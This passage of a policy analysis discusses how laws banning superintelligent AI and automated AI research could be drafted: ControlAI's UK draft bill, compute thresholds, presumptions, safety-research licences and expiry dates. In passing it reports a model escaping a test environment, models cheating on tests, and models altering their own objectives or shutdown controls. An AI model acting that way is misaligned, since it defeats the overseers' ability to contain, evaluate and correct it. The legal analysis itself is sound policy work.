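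The draft by Obernolte and Trahan covers a model only if it is trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks and above the compute threshold. These conditions would exclude the protein model even if it took 10^27 operations to train. They would probably also exclude a research agent built for one purpose from the start, though perhaps not one that a company made by retraining a general model.

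Aguirre combines the two approaches by proposing hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers of systems that are highly autonomous, broadly general and superior in intelligence. The research agent lacks generality, so its developer would not be strictly liable, but the cap on computation for running AI could still limit how many copies worked at once.

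### A published bill with four triggers

ControlAI published the most detailed combination, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The main ban covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can subvert or render ineffective the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Three earlier triggers have their own consequences:

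- Suppliers of large amounts of compute would have to record who uses it and report suspicious use.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Deliberately improving one would count as the main offence.
- Anyone who intentionally worked towards automated AI research would face the same maximum as someone who built a superintelligence, life imprisonment.

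The third trigger applies earlier than Clause A because it covers the attempt, without requiring proof of a speed-up. It requires "material autonomy", meaning that the AI influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and that no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. This is the rule on named human decisions discussed earlier. The tool that tunes settings is still borderline because it optimises a model using settings that nobody approved in advance. To fall outside the trigger, its maker would have to argue that choosing those settings is not a material stage, or that tuning alone is not research "to a substantial extent".

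The published draft contains two cross-referencing errors that a court would notice. The subsection defining material autonomy refers to itself instead of the subsection on automated research, and the penalty for ignoring the required precautions cites the wrong subsection. Parliament could easily correct both, but the bill is unlikely to get that far. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

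### Who may change the numbers

Fixed numbers give companies the clearest notice and are the hardest for a government to weaken quietly, but they become outdated. S. 2938 would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days to recommend a permanent framework, according to congress.wiki, but Congress would still have to enact it. Congress can't compromise by letting an agency make changes subject to a quick veto by one chamber, because the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

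The European Union has more freedom, because the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. Another model is American drug law, which lets the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard. But the order lasts only two years, with one possible extension of a year, while the government completes the normal procedure.

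A statute with Clauses A and B could let the regulator move the multiple between 2 and 4, and the share of work between 50 and 80 per cent, if it published its reasons and gave 60 days' notice. Anything beyond those limits would need a new law. Without the limits, a regulator under a president who dislikes AI rules could set the multiple at 50, and a panicked regulator might set the share at 5 per cent after an accident. A change could not make past conduct criminal, so owners of a newly banned system would need time to hand it over.

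ControlAI's draft lets the home secretary set its numbers, but the home secretary must publish the reasoning behind the required precautions and review it at least every six months. The home secretary could also give an emergency direction to a company that had broken no rule, if one of the four skills was approaching a dangerous level. Each direction would last at most six months, and renewing it would require a statement to Parliament. The draft sets no maximum length for suspension notices.

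### Presumptions

A presumption lets a regulator act on an observable fact when the fact that matters is uncertain. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping a human embryo after the primitive streak, an early structure, has appeared. Since the exact moment it appears is hard to establish, the Act treats the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days. Nobody can rebut this presumption, so a laboratory only has to count days.

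A firm rule like this would be too blunt for AI, because compute indicates danger much less reliably than age indicates an embryo's development. The EU's rebuttable presumption is a better model. A regulator could presume that any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations meets Clause A until its developer shows otherwise. The developer has the records, and if it won't produce them, the regulator could refuse a licence without proving a speed-up.

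In criminal trials, however, an American version of ControlAI's draft would face constitutional trouble. The draft presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence once a developer's work has materially improved one of the four skills, and a failure to take the required precautions can establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a judge can't tell jurors to presume criminal intent unless the defendant disproves it. Jurors may still draw a reasonable inference, as the Court accepted in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979). The draft's treatment of test scores would adapt more easily, since regulations may make a score evidence of a material improvement but not conclusive evidence. An expert could still explain that a model had cheated or that the tester had used a poor scaffold.

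### Licences for safety research

A ban that covers possession would stop researchers from studying the systems it is meant to protect people from. ControlAI's draft has no licence for safety research, and a developer charged with intentionally working on superintelligence could not defend the work as an adjunct to research with another purpose. By contrast, American law lets scientists register to study even the most tightly controlled drugs after the government reviews their qualifications and the merits of the proposed study.

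The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits quantities. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted purposes, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams of them a year for medical or other non-military research need not declare their production. No similarly small quantity exists for an AI model, because one copy can become a million. A research licence would have to specify the building and limit the number of chips, the length of the study and any use of the model to develop others. Some risk would remain even then, because models can escape, as OpenAI's did from a test environment in July 2026.

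The hardest case would be a laboratory that wanted AI to automate safety research, because its agents would need the same skills as the agents in the banned feedback loop. Scher and colleagues discuss a proposal in which AI would do ten years of humanity's safety work in one year. They think it might succeed if a cautious developer ran it, but call it an irresponsible gamble, partly because early systems might be neither trustworthy nor capable enough. A less pessimistic legislature could license such work in small steps, with an inspection before each new model joined the project. It would give up some of Clause A's protection for a chance of making the ban unnecessary.

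### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes Congress reconsider a ban, but it also lets one side end the ban by doing nothing. The 1994 assault weapons ban lapsed after ten years because Congress didn't renew it, but Congress has repeatedly renewed the Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988, which bans guns that can pass through metal detectors undetected. Renewal evidently depends more on political support than on how well the drafters chose the trigger.

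The ban could instead end once certain conditions are met. According to a summary that Ro Khanna shared with CNBC, reported by Stan, his ban would also cover models that changed their own core objectives or shutdown controls. It would last until federal guardrails existed and an agency had approved the activity. The first condition is vague, but the second gives a company something definite to apply for. Scher and colleagues suggest stricter conditions, including a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend), expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A treaty body could weigh these, but a criminal court would struggle to determine the date on which experts had agreed.

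Expiry dates best suit the parts of a law that rest on weak evidence. Emergency orders, presumptions and the numbers in Clauses A and B could lapse after two or three years unless the regulator justified them again. For the ban itself, the law could require Congress to vote every few years and keep the existing rule in force if the vote failed. This would force a review without letting a deadlock legalise a dangerous system.
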